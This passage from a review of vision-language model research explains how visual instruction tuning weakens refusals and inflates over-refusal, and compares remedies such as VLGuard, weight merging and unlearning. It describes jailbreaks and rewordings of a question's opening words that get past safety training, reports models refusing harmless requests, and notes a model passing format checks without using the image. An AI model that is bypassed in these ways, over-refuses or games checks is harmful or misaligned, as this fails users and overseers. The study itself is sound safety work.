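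They then used reinforcement learning on 13,547 examples, with the checking programs supplying the reward. For questions about charts, one program checks the answer's format and another checks its value, and the model earns the full reward only if both are right. The training improved results on their benchmark and on other instruction-following tests.

A model can pass a format check without using the image. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) gives an example from an earlier benchmark, MM-IFEval, in which a model fully met the text constraint without receiving the image.

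## Why do refusals weaken after visual instruction tuning?

Chat models such as Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat refuse many harmful requests before developers connect them to a vision encoder. After visual instruction tuning they refuse fewer, even when the request is plain text. Researchers usually report this as a rise in the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers. Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, often falls too.

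### Comparing tuned models with their backbones

Zong and colleagues gave the same text, with no image, to a backbone and to the tuned model built on it, so any difference in the answers comes from the changed parameters. One of their tests, XSTest, has 200 harmful questions and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to shoot a photo. Another, AdvBench, has only harmful instructions. The table gives the share of requests that each model answered.

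| Model | AdvBench | XSTest, harmful | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 3.28% | 9.5% | 74.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.45% | 26.5% | 91.2% |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 0.38% | 5.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.12% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.00% | 3.0% | 68.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 19.04% | 16.5% | 88.8% |

On XSTest, the smaller LLaVA answered 34 more harmful questions than its backbone and 43 more harmless ones. Llama 2-Chat had much more safety training than Vicuna and gave the fewest harmful answers, yet MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, had the largest rise in harmful answers on AdvBench. Extensive safety training in the backbone evidently doesn't guarantee a safe tuned model, though MiniGPT-v2 also differs from LLaVA in its data and its use of LoRA.

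These rates depend on keyword matching. Any response to a harmful request that lacks a stock refusal phrase counts as a successful attack, even if it is irrelevant.

Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* by labelling 1,800 responses by hand as refusal, neutral, harmful or not applicable. They compared LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 with their backbones. They gave each backbone 40 direct questions and 160 jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals). They gave each tuned model the same 200 prompts twice, once with a relevant picture and once with a blank one.

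All three tuned models gave harmful responses more often than their backbones. For LLaVA, the difference was 6 percentage points on direct questions and 27.5 on jailbreaks. The 6-point difference is weak evidence because it amounts to only two or three of the 40 questions. Annotators also had to use some judgement in labelling the responses, and their agreement on a sample of 100 was 0.674, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Because the tuned models always received an image, the differences could be due to the tuning, the image or both.

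Lee and colleagues applied the LLaVA-1.5 recipe to Llama 2-Chat 7B, first removing any text or image that an automatic filter flagged as unsafe, and tested the model every 400 updates. During training, the attack success rate on text rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while refusals of XSTest's harmless questions fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. On harmful requests with images, the tuned model's attack success rate was 96.2%. Llama 2-Chat can't take images, so there is no earlier rate to compare this with.

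The text figure combines results from two benchmarks. The attack success rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, which includes many disguised requests. The published averages imply that WildJailbreak has about eight times as much weight as SorryBench in the combined figure. For undisguised requests, the increase of about 20 points on SorryBench is probably the better guide.

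### One change or two?

A single change could lead a model both to answer more harmful requests and to refuse fewer harmless ones. Suppose the model refuses whenever its internal estimate of a request's harmfulness exceeds some threshold. If training raises that threshold, the model will answer more requests of both kinds, even if it can still tell them apart as well as before.

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates the threshold from the ability to discriminate. It measures the latter as

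d′ = z(H) − z(F)

In the formula d′ = z(H) − z(F), H is the share of harmful questions refused, F is the share of harmless questions refused, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. On XSTest, Vicuna-7B refused 90.5% of the harmful questions and 26.0% of the harmless ones, so d′ = 1.31 + 0.64 = 1.95. LLaVA-7B refused 73.5% of the harmful questions and 8.8% of the harmless ones, so d′ = 0.63 + 1.35 = 1.98.

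The two values are almost the same. For the 13-billion-parameter pair, d′ rises from 2.28 to 2.33, and from Llama 2-Chat to MiniGPT-v2 it falls from 2.36 to 2.19. With only a few hundred questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Zong and colleagues didn't calculate d′, but these results support their description of the tuned models as having "an increased tendency to accept instructions".

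A second experiment by Lee and colleagues fits this account less well. With Vicuna-7B as the backbone, the attack success rate on text rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, but refusals of harmless questions fell only from 27.3% to 25.3%. A higher threshold for refusing should have reduced both kinds of refusal. But the harmful requests came from different tests, and many were disguised. The tuned model may have become worse at recognising disguised requests while still recognising plain ones.

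Differences in scoring may also explain part of the disagreement. Zong and colleagues' figures imply that LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 8.8% of the harmless questions, compared with Lee and colleagues' 25.3% for the same backbone and recipe. The two studies also differ on untuned Llama 2-Chat, at 31.6% and 68.0%. In *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) tested the released LLaVA-1.5-7B with keyword scoring and found that it refused 8.0% of harmless questions, close to Zong and colleagues' 8.8%.

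### Harmful examples in the training data

A model could learn to comply with harmful requests if some of its training responses do so. Zong and colleagues searched LLaVA-1.5's data with Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It flagged 247 examples, about one in 2,700, including explicit sexual material, insults aimed at religions, references to drug abuse and jailbreak prompts. They then retrained the models without the flagged examples and measured the share of XSTest's harmful questions that each model answered.

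| Model | Backbone | All data | Flagged examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, full fine-tuning | 9.5% | 26.5% | 22.5% |
| 7B, LoRA | 9.5% | 31.0% | 21.5% |
| 13B, full fine-tuning | 5.5% | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| 13B, LoRA | 5.5% | 14.5% | 10.5% |

After the examples were removed, the fully fine-tuned 7B model regained only 4 of the 17 points it had lost. The 13B model recovered most of its loss and ended up only two questions worse than its backbone, but it still answered 1.73% of AdvBench requests, compared with the backbone's 0.38%.

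Refusals weakened more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning when models were trained on all the data, even though LoRA changes fewer parameters. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA picks up a small set of harmful examples more readily. The 7B results support this, since the gap between the two methods disappeared after the harmful examples were removed, but the 13B gap on XSTest remained.

Llama-Guard misses some harmful text, so the cleaned data may still have contained some. But Lee and colleagues filtered with a later version of Llama-Guard, removed flagged images too, and still recorded a large loss. Harmful examples therefore probably contribute to the loss but are not its main cause.

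Harmful data can do much more damage when it is concentrated. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model already tuned for images and safety, on 1,500 examples that paired photographs of faces with racist answers. They asked the trained model ordinary questions on unrelated subjects, and another model scored its responses for misalignment from 0 to 100.

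The average score on questions with images rose from 1.4 before training to 70.7 after, and the trained model scored 41.2 on text-only questions. All the training examples contained pictures, which may be why the behaviour carried over more strongly to questions with pictures. Gulati and Raval kept the worst of three responses to each question, which raises the scores, but they report the same trends when averaging all three.

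A model trained on a mixture with 10% harmful examples scored 39.12. The paper reports the same score and margin of error for a different model, trained on entirely harmful data with a LoRA rank of 8, so one of the figures may be a mistake. Even 10% is about 270 times the share that Llama-Guard flagged in LLaVA's data. The experiment also measured harmful content in answers to ordinary questions, whereas the loss of refusals concerns harmful requests. It therefore shows the risk of deliberately or carelessly harmful datasets more than it explains what ordinary tuning does.

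### Training without refusals

Harmless data could weaken refusals because it contains almost no examples of refusal. Nearly every response in a visual instruction dataset does what the instruction asks, so training on it does not reinforce refusing when a refusal is needed.

Visual instruction tuning could weaken refusals in two ways. The model might forget which requests are harmful, as Pantazopoulos and colleagues propose but do not test. Or it might still recognise harmful requests but develop a strong tendency to answer. General forgetting seems unlikely, because Lee and colleagues' tuned Llama 2-Chat kept its average score on seven text benchmarks while its refusals fell sharply.

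Wang and colleagues tested the second possibility by teaching LLaVA-1.5-7B to refuse without teaching it anything about harm. They took 2,000 harmless conversations about medical images and replaced one answer in each with a stock refusal. They then fine-tuned the model on these conversations and 5,000 examples from its original training data.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with images answered (MM-SafetyBench) | 96.4% | 5.6% |
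| Harmful text questions answered (XSTest) | 24.5% | 18.0% |
| Harmless text questions answered (XSTest) | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy on VizWiz, questions about photographs | 55.1% | 55.9% |

Refusals made up 28.6% of the new training examples. After training, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests with images and did as well as before on VizWiz. If it had only learned to refuse at random at that rate, it would still have answered about 70% of the harmful requests, and its VizWiz accuracy would have dropped sharply. Wang and colleagues conclude that visual instruction tuning obscures a model's safety training without erasing it. They attribute this to a compliance bias, meaning that the model learns from the data to answer every prompt that comes with an image.

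The model may also have learned to refuse unfamiliar material, since all the refusal examples involved medical images and all the ordinary examples came from data it had already seen. It answered 99.9% of a sample from LLaVA-1.5's own data, but only 88.4% of a sample from another harmless dataset, MMInstruct. That drop is too small to explain a fall of 91 points on harmful requests, but it suggests that the model didn't base its refusals on harm alone.

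The small gain on text is consistent with a bias tied to images. The new data contained no information about harm, so training on them could only help the model use knowledge it still had. The model already refused three quarters of the harmful questions in text form, so such training could add fewer refusals there.

Refusals had much less effect when Wang and colleagues mixed them into visual instruction tuning from the start. Adding refusals equal to 2% and 5% of the original dataset's size reduced the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench only to 58.9% and 60.1%, respectively. On FigStep, another test of harmful requests with images, the rate stayed above 99%. The 2% mixture contained about 13,000 refusals, more than six times as many as the later fine-tuning used. The share of refusals in the training data, or their position at the end of training, therefore seems to matter more than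 their number.

### Changes inside the backbone

Some researchers attribute refusals to particular layers of a language model. Earlier work on Llama 2-Chat identified layers 6 to 14 as the most important for recognising malicious requests. Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to the model before and after visual instruction tuning and compared its internal vectors at each layer. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was near 1 in the earliest layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14 and about 0.2 in the deepest layers.

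Similarity alone can't show the cause, because the layers that changed most were not the ones linked to safety. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the tuning with different groups of layers frozen.

| Frozen layers | Attack success rate, text | Attack success rate, images | Average on image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 97.3% | 64.3 |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 65.1 |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 65.2 |
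| 15–31 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 48.3 |

Only freezing layers 6 to 14 helped, and it didn't lower the average on image benchmarks. This is better evidence that changes in those layers contribute to the weakening of refusals. But text attacks still succeeded about four times as often as they did against the original backbone (10.4%), and the success rate with images barely fell. With Vicuna as the backbone, freezing the same layers lowered the success rate of text attacks from 58.7% to 47.6%.

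The model with no frozen layers has an attack success rate of 58.6% in this experiment but 54.4% in the main results. The difference is unexplained, since both are described as the same backbone with the same training. The 17-point benefit of freezing layers 6 to 14 is much larger than this 4.2-point difference, but the smaller effects of freezing other layers may not be meaningful.

### The effect of an image

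A tuned model may refuse a request given as text alone but answer it when an image is present, so changed parameters can't be the whole explanation. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) gave tuned models the same 1,110 harmful requests with different images or none. The requests made sense without a picture, and the original pictures were harmless. Another language model judged whether each response was safe.

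| Input | Unsafe responses, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe responses, LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Text and a caption of the picture | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Text and a blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% |
| Text and the original picture | 61.5% | 31.8% |

A blank image had nearly as large an effect as a real picture on the smaller model and a larger effect on the 13B model, so the picture's content can't be the main cause. The gap was much smaller on a second set of requests, all jailbreaks. The 7B model gave unsafe responses to 12.7% of these requests as text alone and 21.5% with a picture.

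Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker refusals to a shift in the model's internal representations. When they plotted the vectors from the last layer, inputs with an image formed a separate group from text-only inputs, even if the image was blank or noisy. They argue that the backbone learned to refuse in the region where text-only inputs fall, and that adding an image moves the input out of that region.

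They tested this by reversing the shift. If h(x, I) is the internal vector for a request x with image I, and I₀ is a meaningless image, the corrected vector is

h* = h(x, I) + [h(x) − h(x, I₀)]

The term in brackets estimates how the vector would move if the image were removed. Applying the correction lowered LLaVA-7B's unsafe rate from 61.5% to 3.2%, while its LLaVA-Bench score fell only from 79.2 to 77.3. This result is stronger evidence than the plot, because changing the representation also changed the behaviour.

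Liu and colleagues treat text-only input as a test of the backbone, but the model they test has already been through visual instruction tuning. Their results therefore don't show why refusals are weaker with images. The backbone's safety training may never have covered visual tokens, or visual instruction tuning may have taught the model to answer whenever it receives them. To find out, researchers could test a model after connector training alone, when the backbone still has its original parameters. If it already answered harmful requests with images, instruction tuning couldn't be the original cause.

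In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) studied Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL 3.5 8B. For each layer, they computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average vector for text requests the model accepted from the average for requests it refused. At most layers, strengthening this direction made the models refuse unsafe images more often than safe ones, so a signal learned from text also worked for images.

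But in Gemma 3, the vectors for safe and unsafe images both pointed strongly along the refusal direction, and in the other two models that direction separated them only slightly better. When D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average vector for randomly coloured images, the separation improved in all three models, because the presence of an image had been masking the difference between safe and unsafe content. The presence of an image also moved Gemma 3's vectors toward refusal, so moving away from text-only input doesn't necessarily make a model more compliant.

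### Refusals in newer models

Most of the direct evidence comes from models with 7 or 13 billion parameters released in 2023 or early 2024. Many of them use Vicuna, which learned to refuse largely from ChatGPT conversations. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 472 harmful requests. The table shows the refusal rates of six of them, as judged by GPT-4o.

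| Model | Text only | With a blank image | With a harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 67.8% |

Adding an image barely changes how often most of these models refuse, though Qwen3-VL-2B refuses more often with one. A blank image affects them far less than it affected LLaVA-1.5. However, Li and colleagues chose requests that models consistently refused as text, so the rates don't apply to harmful requests in general. They also didn't test the separate backbones, so the newer models may still refuse less often than their backbones do. Later training may have restored refusals that visual instruction tuning weakened.

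Refusal in these models still depends mainly on text. When Li and colleagues disabled an average of 88 neurons (individual internal values) that they had linked to refusing harmful text, refusals of direct harmful requests fell by an average of 43 percentage points. Disabling the few neurons they could link to harmful images changed the rate by only about one point. The pattern held in models built on a pretrained backbone and in those described as natively multimodal.

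Refusal rates also depend on the type of task. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares harmful questions about an image with harmful requests to locate something in it. On one set of images, the same model refused 45.7% of the questions but only 4.9% of the requests to locate something. The model could have learned a compliance bias from object-location training data with few refusals, but the comparison doesn't test this directly.

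## Can refusals be restored without refusing harmless requests?

A few thousand examples are enough to make a tuned model refuse most plainly harmful requests again. Keeping it from also refusing harmless requests is harder, and estimates of how often it refuses them vary widely with the training method and the test.

### How VLGuard works

After measuring the loss of refusals, Zong and colleagues built a dataset, VLGuard, to restore them. Its training set has 2,000 images from existing collections, including hateful memes, misleading advertisements and private photographs. GPT-4V wrote the instructions and responses.

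- Each of the 977 harmful images has one instruction, and the response explains why the image is unsafe.
- Each of the 1,023 safe images has two instructions. One is harmless and gets an ordinary answer, while the other is harmful and gets a refusal.

This makes 977 + 2 × 1,023 = 3,023 pairs, and about two thirds of the responses are refusals. Every safe image appears with both kinds of instruction, so the image alone doesn't determine whether the model should refuse.

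Zong and colleagues trained models on VLGuard in two ways. Mixed training adds VLGuard to the visual instruction data and trains on both together. They report that VLGuard makes up 0.3% of LLaVA-1.5's second-stage data, which is correct when counting images, but its share is about 0.45% when counting pairs. Post-hoc training fine-tunes a finished model on VLGuard and 5,000 random examples from the model's original data, which took less than an hour on two A100 chips for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

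The next table gives the share of requests that each model answered. FigStep shows the harmful request as text inside a picture.

| Requests | Vicuna-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Mixed | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, harmful text | 3.3% | 6.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| AdvBench with a jailbreak phrase | 69.4% | 78.3% | 10.6% | 13.1% |
| XSTest, harmful text | 9.5% | 26.5% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| XSTest, harmless text | 74.0% | 91.2% | 82.4% | 80.8% |
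| FigStep, harmful | – | 90.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VLGuard, harmful request about a safe image | – | 87.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| VLGuard, harmful image | – | 72.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Post-hoc and mixed training both made the model safer on text than its backbone, and it still answered more harmless questions than the backbone did. On XSTest, d′ rose from 1.98 for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 2.43 after post-hoc training and 2.68 after mixed training. This score measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless questions, so on this test the safety data did more than make the model refuse more often.

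The safety examples apparently need to include images. When Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with a text-only safety dataset, the model answered none of the requests in AdvBench but 87.0% of those in FigStep.

### Less favourable results

Lee and colleagues also trained their visually tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on VLGuard. They either mixed the dataset into visual instruction tuning or trained on it afterwards, which they call sequential learning.

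| Model | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless requests refused | Average on image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 10.4% | – | 68.0% | – |
| After visual instruction tuning | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3 |
| VLGuard mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1 |
| VLGuard afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3 |

In both studies, mixed training nearly eliminated harmful answers to requests with images. Their text results differ partly because AdvBench's requests are undisguised, while Lee and colleagues' text figure mostly reflects WildJailbreak, where mixing in VLGuard lowered attack success only from 58.1% to 48.6%.

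Sequential training restored refusals almost completely, but it also made models refuse most harmless questions. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna, sequential training raised refusals of harmless questions from 25.3% to 92.8%, far above the backbone's 27.3%. With Llama 2-Chat, the rate was 73.2%, not far above the backbone's own 68.0%, so that result alone could have reflected a return to the backbone's caution.

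### Do ordinary examples explain the difference?

Lee and colleagues say they used only VLGuard in their sequential training. Zong and colleagues also included 5,000 ordinary examples in their post-hoc training, and tested the effect of leaving them out.

| Data for post-hoc training | Harmless questions refused (XSTest) | Harmful questions answered (XSTest) | Average on image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
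| None (original LLaVA-1.5-7B) | 8.8% | 26.5% | 61.4 |
| VLGuard only | 58.4% | 0.0% | 61.6 |
| VLGuard + 5,000 LLaVA examples | 19.2% | 6.0% | 62.8 |
| VLGuard + 5,000 text-only examples | 18.9% | 8.5% | 61.5 |

The ordinary examples cut refusals of harmless questions by two thirds, so their absence probably explains much of the over-refusal in Lee and colleagues' study. The examples don't need to contain images, since text-only instructions worked about as well. The ordinary examples also brought back a few harmful answers.

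The missing examples don't fully explain the difference, because the two studies report refusal rates of 58.4% and 92.8% even with the same backbone and VLGuard alone. Some of this gap may come from scoring, since their results for the model already differed by 16.5 points before any safety training.

The missing examples also don't account for the damage to other abilities. When Zong and colleagues used VLGuard alone, the average score on image benchmarks didn't change. When Lee and colleagues did so, nearly all of the loss came from MME, where accuracy fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. The other two benchmarks fell by 5.2 and 2.8 points. Random guessing on MME would score about 50%, so a model that scores 2% has probably stopped giving a plain "yes" or "no", perhaps because it refuses or explains instead. It may still be able to read images. Zong and colleagues didn't test on MME, so their models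 could have had the same fault.

### Preference tuning with SPA-VL

Preference tuning is another way to teach refusal. Lee and colleagues used DPO on a vision-language model built on Tulu-2 7B, which shares Llama 2's architecture but has had only supervised fine-tuning. They tried two datasets: SPA-VL, which pairs a better and a worse response to each safety-related question about an image, and SafeRLHF, which contains text-only safety preferences.

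| Preferences | Attack success, text | Attack success, images | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% |
| SafeRLHF, text only | 40.9% | 90.8% | 18.8% |
| SPA-VL, with images | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% |

Training on SPA-VL improved safety on both text-only requests and requests with images, but nearly tripled refusals of harmless requests. MME accuracy also fell from 63.2% to 50.2%, while scores on the other two image benchmarks hardly changed. The text-only preferences barely improved safety with images, and the same was true of Zong and colleagues' text-only safety data. These models have a different backbone from the VLGuard models above, but the pattern was similar with Vicuna. After training on SPA-VL, attacks still succeeded 33.9% of the time on text and 21.3% with images, and the model refused 57.0% of harmless questions.

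### Merging two models

Lee and colleagues recommend weight merging, which averages the parameters of two models with the same architecture. They started from one visually tuned Llama 2-Chat and made two versions of it. One had further training on VLGuard, and the other on ordinary conversations about images. If θ_safe and θ_chat are their parameters, the merged model is

θ = α · θ_safe + (1 − α) · θ_chat

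With α = 0.4, a parameter that is 0.10 in the safety model and 0.20 in the chat model becomes 0.16. Since both models were trained from the same starting model, the result equals the starting model plus 40% of the changes from safety training and 60% of the changes from chat training.

The merged model's attack success rate was 0.3% on text and 0.7% with images, as low as the safety model's. It averaged 61.6 on image benchmarks, compared with 42.3 for the safety model and 64.3 for the model before safety training. Less than half of the change from safety training was evidently enough to keep the refusals, which suggests that sequential training had changed the model more than necessary.

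Merging worked less well with Vicuna. It reduced refusals of harmless questions from 92.8% to 31.1%, close to the 25.3% before safety training, and attack success stayed near 1%. But the average on image benchmarks rose only from 39.9 to 49.4, well short of the original 61.1.

Lee and colleagues chose α using the average of safety and accuracy on the same benchmarks they report, which may overstate the merged model's performance. They did not consider over-refusal in that choice. They also did not compare merging with sequential training that includes ordinary examples, a simpler way to limit the damage.

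### Refusals tied to opening words

A model that refuses the right test questions may have learned to refuse for the wrong reason. In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the opening words of VLGuard's training questions. One common question word opened more than 80% of the harmless questions, and another word opened only harmful ones. A model can therefore get many training examples right from the question's opening word.

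To test this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with mixed VLGuard training, they reworded questions without changing the topic. When they gave harmful questions an opening typical of harmless ones, the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 24.7% with one rewording and to 55.0% with three tries. Paraphrases without that opening had little effect. When they gave harmless questions an opening typical of harmful ones, the refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 91.8%. Blurring the images or adding noise hardly changed these results, so the shortcut lies in the text.

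The attack figures are probably too high. Chen and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if it wasn't a refusal and another model rated it a clear, detailed answer to the question. The rating didn't measure harm, so a responsible answer could count as a successful attack. The jump in refusals of harmless questions doesn't depend on this rating and is the stronger evidence.

Zong and colleagues left all privacy examples out of the safety data, and the trained model still refused every harmful privacy image in the test. They interpret this as generalisation to a new kind of harm, but similar wording across the categories could have produced the same result through the shortcut.

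### Unlearning instead of refusal examples

Chen and colleagues propose machine unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge without giving the model refusals to copy. Their best method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal representation of harmful material. For a harmful question and answer x, it minimises

loss = ‖M(x) − c · v‖²

Here M(x) is the internal vector at some early layers, v is a random vector and c sets its size. Two further terms preserve the model's behaviour on harmless data. One is the ordinary training loss, and the other keeps the internal vectors close to their original values.

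| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attack success, original wording | Attack success, three rewordings | Harmless refused, original wording | Harmless refused, one rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

Unlearning nearly removed the sensitivity to opening words and lowered accuracy on each of four image benchmarks by less than two points, but it did not restore refusals. When asked harmful questions in their original wording, the RMU model refused only 4.8% of the time and gave an irrelevant answer 94.0% of the time. Such answers withhold the harmful content but give the user no explanation or safer alternative. The over-refusal measure counts only refusals, so it would not detect irrelevant answers to harmless questions. A second method, NPO, which treats harmful data as negative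 examples, produced a roughly even mix of refusals and irrelevant answers.

### Training on threatening pictures

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, also avoid refusal examples, but they don't target harmful answers. They had GPT-4o-mini turn abstracts of AI safety papers into descriptions of ominous scenes, then generated 700 images of things like dark laboratories and warning signs. GPT-4o-mini also wrote 4,200 neutral questions and answers, such as what the image shows or what the place might be used for, with no refusals or warnings. They hypothesize that a model trained on enough threatening scenes becomes more cautious in general.

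The next table averages attack success over three tests with images and compares the method, VSFA, with VLGuard.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | VLGuard | VSFA | Harmless refused, VLGuard | Harmless refused, VSFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.77% | 14.37% | 14.18% | 8.95% | 2.62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.12% | 15.98% | 15.88% | 10.82% | 3.45% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 48.52% | 19.26% | 18.68% | 13.28% | 2.35% |
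| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.71% | 23.97% | 23.76% | 12.65% | 1.82% |

The two methods are almost equally safe on average, and VSFA refuses far fewer harmless questions. This is surprising because visual instruction tuning on harmless data usually weakens refusals.

The main thing missing from the evidence is a control with ordinary pictures. Training on thousands of neutral descriptions could lower attack success simply by making a model describe a picture when it would otherwise have followed the harmful instruction inside it. Yang and colleagues found that all 12 visual styles they tried worked about equally well, which they attribute to the threatening content, but the same result would appear if any set of neutral descriptions lowered attack success. Other results fit their explanation better. Training on data written by GPT-5 left FigStep attack success at 22.8%, compared with 12.0% for data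 written by GPT-4o-mini. The answers were of similar length, but the GPT-5 images looked less threatening. They also found an internal feature associated with words such as "warning" and "refuse", and strengthening it lowered attack success.

The refusal rates are also favourable because they come from MM-Vet, whose questions mostly don't resemble harmful requests and so are unlikely to make a model over-refuse. GPT-4o judged all the results, and the training images were all synthetic. The VLGuard baseline may also be weak, since LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 8.8% of FigStep requests here but none in Zong and colleagues' tests.

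### Over-refusal with images

How much a model over-refuses depends greatly on which harmless requests the test uses. Three studies tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with VLGuard mixed into its training data, and the highest over-refusal rate they found was 16 times the lowest.

| Harmless requests | Without VLGuard | With VLGuard |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard's own test, with images | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| XSTest, text | 8.8% | 17.6% |
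| OR-Bench, text | 20.9% | 56.8% |
| OR-Bench with a blank image | 4.8% | 71.9% |
| SPA-VL, with images | 14.7% | 68.7% |

The OR-Bench figures come from *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which used 1,319 harmless requests written to sound risky. Its comparison model is the LLaVA version without the flagged harmful examples. On these harder requests, VLGuard didn't improve the model's ability to tell harmful from harmless. With text alone, d′ was 1.11 without VLGuard and 0.96 with it. The improvement on XSTest therefore seems limited to easier cases, and elsewhere the safety data mainly made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

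These rates also depend on how refusals are scored. VLGuard's own refusal detector searches for fixed phrases, and *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) points out that these include "self-care" and "harm reduction", which also occur in helpful answers. Rates from that detector are therefore upper bounds. The OR-Bench rates don't have this problem because they come from a model that read each answer.

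A blank image had opposite effects on the two LLaVA versions, making the one with VLGuard stricter and the other more permissive. Zhang and colleagues measured such shifts in 17 models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for 22 settings in all. They calculated the refusal threshold as

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where H and F are again the shares of harmful and harmless requests refused. A lower c means more refusals of both kinds. The blank image clearly moved the threshold in 17 settings, with 10 becoming stricter and 7 looser. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0% to 74.1%. An ordinary photograph usually had about the same effect, while text of the same length mostly didn't.

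This contradicts the 2026 safety-neuron study's conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the text. That study used harmful requests that models already refused consistently as text, so adding an image could hardly increase refusals, and the study couldn't detect over-refusal. For models that become stricter, a text-only safety test would miss most of the over-refusal that ordinary users experience.

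Better harmless examples in the training data may make models less likely to refuse harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* trains Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful requests to locate something in an image. It balances these refusals with harmless requests on similar subjects, which it pairs with the model's own answers, keeping only those that locate the right target. On one test, the share of harmful location requests the model refused rose from 9.7% to 96.5%.

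The refusal rate on MOSSBench, a set of harmless questions with images that tend to trigger refusals, rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. It reached 55.0% when the researchers removed the safety examples phrased as ordinary questions and kept only those phrased as location requests. In a study the paper cites, VLGuard training raised the rate from 21.0% to 95.0% for the reasoning version of the same model.

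## Do errors and biases in the training responses make models describe things that are not there?

In several experiments, training the same model on different responses changed how often it hallucinated, so the data are clearly one cause. Errors in the responses are part of the problem, but training on correct responses can also lead a model to guess, if they mention details the model can't make out or almost never say that something is absent.

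### Counting absent objects in descriptions

The usual tests look for the simplest kind of hallucination, an object that isn't in the picture. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which compares the objects a caption mentions with human captions and object labels for the same picture. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

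CHAIRₛ = captions with an absent object / all captions

Suppose a model writes two captions for the car park photograph, "Two people load a suitcase into a car beside a bench" and "A bicycle stands near a car". Of the six object mentions, only the bench is absent from the photograph, so CHAIRᵢ is 1/6, or 17%. One of the two captions mentions an absent object, so CHAIRₛ is 1/2, or 50%. The first caption also gets the number of people wrong, but CHAIR doesn't count that error.

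A model can get a perfect CHAIR score by producing very short captions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports recall, the share of the labelled objects that the caption mentions. The labels for the car park photograph cover five kinds of object, so the caption "A car" would have a CHAIR of 0% but a recall of only 20%.

The wording of the request matters too. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked models for either "a short caption" or "a brief description".

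| Model | Request | Average length | CHAIRᵢ | CHAIRₛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Short caption | 64.3 | 10.5% | 32.7% |
| LLaVA | Brief description | 90.7 | 18.8% | 62.7% |
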